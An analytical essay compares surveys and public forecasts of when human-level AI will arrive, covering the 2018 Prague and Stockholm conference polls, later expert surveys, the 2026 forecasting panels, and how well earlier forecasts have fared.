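| Philosophy-of-AI conference attendees | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Greek AI association members | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

At the time of the poll, the AGI attendees' 50% date was 28 years away, about a quarter less than the 36 or 37 years for the other groups. The 2018 gap was in the same direction but larger, with the Prague attendees' forecasts about half as long as those of the ICML and IJCAI attendees. The earlier gap is also less reliable, since the groups barely differed on the 10% date, and the mean 50% dates of the AGI attendees and the most-cited authors were 2073 and 2072. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, and people tend to choose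 round years, so a few different answers could have moved that group's 50% date from 2050 to 2040.

AI Impacts' list of surveys shows no gap between those two groups in this poll. It gives 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors, but those are Müller and Bostrom's figures for all four groups combined, so this looks like a copying error. The pooled median of 2040 also depends heavily on who replied, because AGI attendees supplied 72 of the 170 responses and every other group's median was 2048 or later.

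Public predictions show a larger difference. Among those made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median predicted year of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People made these predictions over at least 12 years, so there is no single starting point, but counting from 2006, the medians are 27 and 45 years away, a ratio of 0.6. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic by 60 or more.

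The gap recurs, but each recurrence shouldn't count as fresh evidence that AGI researchers know something others don't. The AGI conference is held every year and draws a regular crowd, so some of the people who answered in Oxford in 2012 may well have answered again in Prague. The older data show that this community has long expected human-level AI earlier than other researchers do.

### A second poll in Prague, and early dates from non-experts

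GoodAI, the conference's host, and SingularityNET, another AI company, ran their own poll of attendees in Prague. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within 10 years, another 28% said 20 years, and 2% said never. The median is therefore between 10 and 20 years, which is consistent with the 15 years that HLAI attendees gave Gruetzemacher and colleagues for AI to perform 90% of human tasks.

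The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the article gives no sample size or definition and some people probably answered both questionnaires. Both sponsors also had a business interest in human-level AI being close. SingularityNET's chief executive, Ben Goertzel, told the conference that it was less than ten years away, and GoodAI's Marek Rosa thought it could happen "any day". Other speakers were far more cautious. Irakli Beridze of the United Nations saw no indication that anyone was near AGI, and Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs put it between 20 and 2,000 years away.

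People with no inside knowledge can also give early dates. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-experts. AI Impacts lists their median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI as 2061 for the AI experts, 2065 for the robotics experts and 2039 for the non-experts. The AI experts' date was 44 years away, twice as far as the non-experts' 22 years. The attendees surveyed in Prague and Stockholm a year later also differed by a factor of two. The non-experts' earlier date is unlikely to reflect an understanding of AI that the experts lacked.

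Non-experts gave earlier dates than experts in Walsh's survey, but they don't always. In AI Impacts' collection of public predictions, people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists had a median of 2101, half a century later than the AI researchers. Walsh's survey still shows that a group without expertise can give a timeline half as long as the experts', so the size of the Prague gap is not evidence of expertise.

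### How mainstream forecasts have moved

The best record of mainstream opinion since 2018 is a series of surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the October 2023 survey.

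That survey covered six publication venues, while the 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML. IJCAI was one of the new venues, and researchers from the new venues held similar views to those from the old ones. This similarity supports Gruetzemacher and colleagues' decision to treat ICML and IJCAI attendees as one group, and makes it unlikely that the wider sample caused the 13-year shift.

The 2047 date combines two question formats. Respondents asked for a number of years, as in the 2018 survey, put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. In the format that matches 2018, mainstream researchers in 2023 were therefore almost as optimistic about HLMI as the HLAI attendees had been about AI doing 90% of human tasks, which is an easier milestone.

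As in the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave much later dates when asked about jobs. Their 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey but still almost 70 years after their date for HLMI. If the same people can hold both views, it's hard to say which date is the mainstream forecast.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a newer and more selective source. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round, in which the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

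Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Like the exclusion of "never" answers in 2018, this assumption makes the dates earlier. A 50% chance overall corresponds to a 62.5% chance if AGI does arrive before 2100. That is halfway between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional date would be around 2057.

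### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects far faster change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecasts look like this beside the two surveys:

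| Source | Asked or published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
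| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

These milestones differ too much to subtract one date from the other. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and be accepted by a majority of panelists. An AI company could have such a system internally well before it meets those conditions. But Lifland and colleagues give the earlier date even though their milestone requires beating top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, as the panel's requires. The differences in wording can explain some of the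 two-decade gap, but surely not most of it.

Timing probably explains some more of the difference. Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The expert panel had answered half a year earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other people who shortened their timelines after METR's report, and many who remain sceptical.

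The AI Futures Project's members can be suspected of self-selection, as the Prague attendees can, but they publish their methods. They extrapolated several trends and also ran a model of AI research, which mostly produced dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 for the first milestone. Outsiders can dispute each step of this work, which they couldn't do if they had only a number of years. The model also failed recently. Three months earlier, its most aggressive version had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the members infer from METR's estimate.

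AI company staff might differ from other experts today, as AGI researchers did in 2018. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents divided 100% probability between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

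The groups gave similar answers. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%, so the non-experts were again the most inclined to expect fast change. Karger and colleagues combined company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The middle half of this group gave the rapid scenario between 5% and 20%, compared with 7% to 20% for economists. Opinions varied far more within groups than between them. A quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario less than about 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%.

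The AI experts did stand out in their forecasts of AI's consequences. If progress is rapid, their median forecast for annual US economic growth around 2050 was 5.3%, compared with 3.5% for the economists.

This contradicts the 2018 result less than it seems to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that their two groups agreed about the near term and disagreed about later dates, and 2030 was at most five years away when Karger and colleagues asked. Combining company staff with policy researchers could also hide a difference between them. The final sample included only 27 company staff. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average, so the people at AI companies with the most extreme views, or the least time, may be missing.

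### The 2018 forecasts so far

The HLAI attendees' median date for AI to do 90% of human tasks, 2033, and the pooled median, 2043, are both still in the future. A single outcome will be weak evidence about either forecast, because a 50% forecast gives the event an even chance of happening after the predicted date.

The forecasts of task shares come due sooner. The pooled medians were 40% of human tasks by 2023 and 60% by 2028. To score them, someone would have to measure what share of all paid tasks AI can do, physical ones included, and no such measurement seems to exist for 2023 or 2026. The available figures are about something else:

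- Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the share of work tasks done with AI assistance at 5.7% at the end of 2025. This measures use, and AI can be capable of far more than people use it for.
- METR measures how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete at a given success rate. In May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The tasks are all in software.

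The accuracy of these forecasts could depend on physical work. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of human tasks are physical and AI can do a tenth of those. If it can also do 90% of the other tasks, the total is 58%, very close to the forecast for 2028. If it can do only half of them, the total is 34%, below even the forecast for 2023. Physical work also matters for the later dates. If more than a tenth of human tasks remain out of reach because they need a capable body, AI that automates all office work still won't satisfy the 90% narrow scenario. Lifland and colleagues could therefore be right about 2027 even if the 2018 respondents' 90% milestone is still years away.

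The baseline also makes the forecasts hard to judge. The median respondent believed that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, before any of today's language models existed. Anyone who counted that generously would probably also accept the forecasts of 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028, while a stricter judge would reject all three figures.

A perfect measurement would still not settle which conference's attendees were the better forecasters, because the two groups gave similar forecasts for this decade.

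Shorter-range forecasts from the last two years give some indirect evidence, and they mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of the year.

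Forecasts about mathematics were further off. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the seven. Experts on a panel questioned in 2025 had disagreed about when this would happen. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance of AI solving one of these problems by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

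People with early timelines have forecast AI progress more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a group in which half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and finds that their median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability were mostly accurate. The AI Futures Project moderately overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd compared several kinds of forecasters and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

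This makes the Prague dates look more plausible than they did in 2018 and the Stockholm dates less plausible, but it is difficult to say by how much. Nearly all of these successes are in coding, mathematics and revenue, and none is in physical work. Forecasting next year's benchmark score is also a different skill from predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts cannot yet have a track record in predictions of that second kind.

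### Right dates, wrong reasons?

If AI can do 90% of human tasks by around 2033, the HLAI attendees will have been right about the date. Whether that shows foresight depends on how they arrived at it. The academic programme in Prague centred on cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind built from interacting parts) and neural-symbolic methods. Progress since then has come largely from deep learning at a much larger scale, an approach that many there thought incomplete. The drivers Todd names are training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models more computation while they answer, and the software that lets them work as agents.

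Müller and Bostrom ran the one survey that asked about both methods and dates, and they found no relevant correlation between the two. Their respondents chose the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Integrated cognitive architectures got 42.0%, artificial neural networks 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. The AGI attendees and the most-cited authors differed clearly only on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. It got 46% among AGI attendees and 0% among the most-cited authors, and it has played no part in the progress since.

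The AGI researchers' early dates didn't depend on a particular method, so the success of a different method doesn't refute them. But this also means the dates probably came from a general sense that the problem was solvable soon, which selection for optimists would produce.

A defender of the Prague attendees could reply that they were right on the more basic point that general systems were a realistic goal, at a time when most of the field was building narrow ones. Few narrow-AI researchers planned for models as general as today's leading ones. Goertzel also argued in Prague that the core algorithms already existed and only needed to be connected in new ways. AI agents that combine a neural network with search, calculators and ordinary code are fairly close to that idea.

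The 2018 data give this reply little support. If HLAI attendees had special insight into general systems, their forecasts should have been earlier than other attendees' forecasts by a wider margin in the broad scenarios than in the narrow ones. For 90% of human tasks, the gap between the conferences was almost the same in both scenarios. For 99%, it was somewhat larger in the broad scenario, as predicted, but the difference was small compared with the margin of error.

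An exchange at the end of the Prague meeting suggests the same thing, though the World Economic Forum warns that the participants were partly joking. Asked when human-level AI would arrive, Goertzel said 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday. Tomas Mikolov, whose research on neural language models was part of the work that led to today's systems, guessed 50 years.
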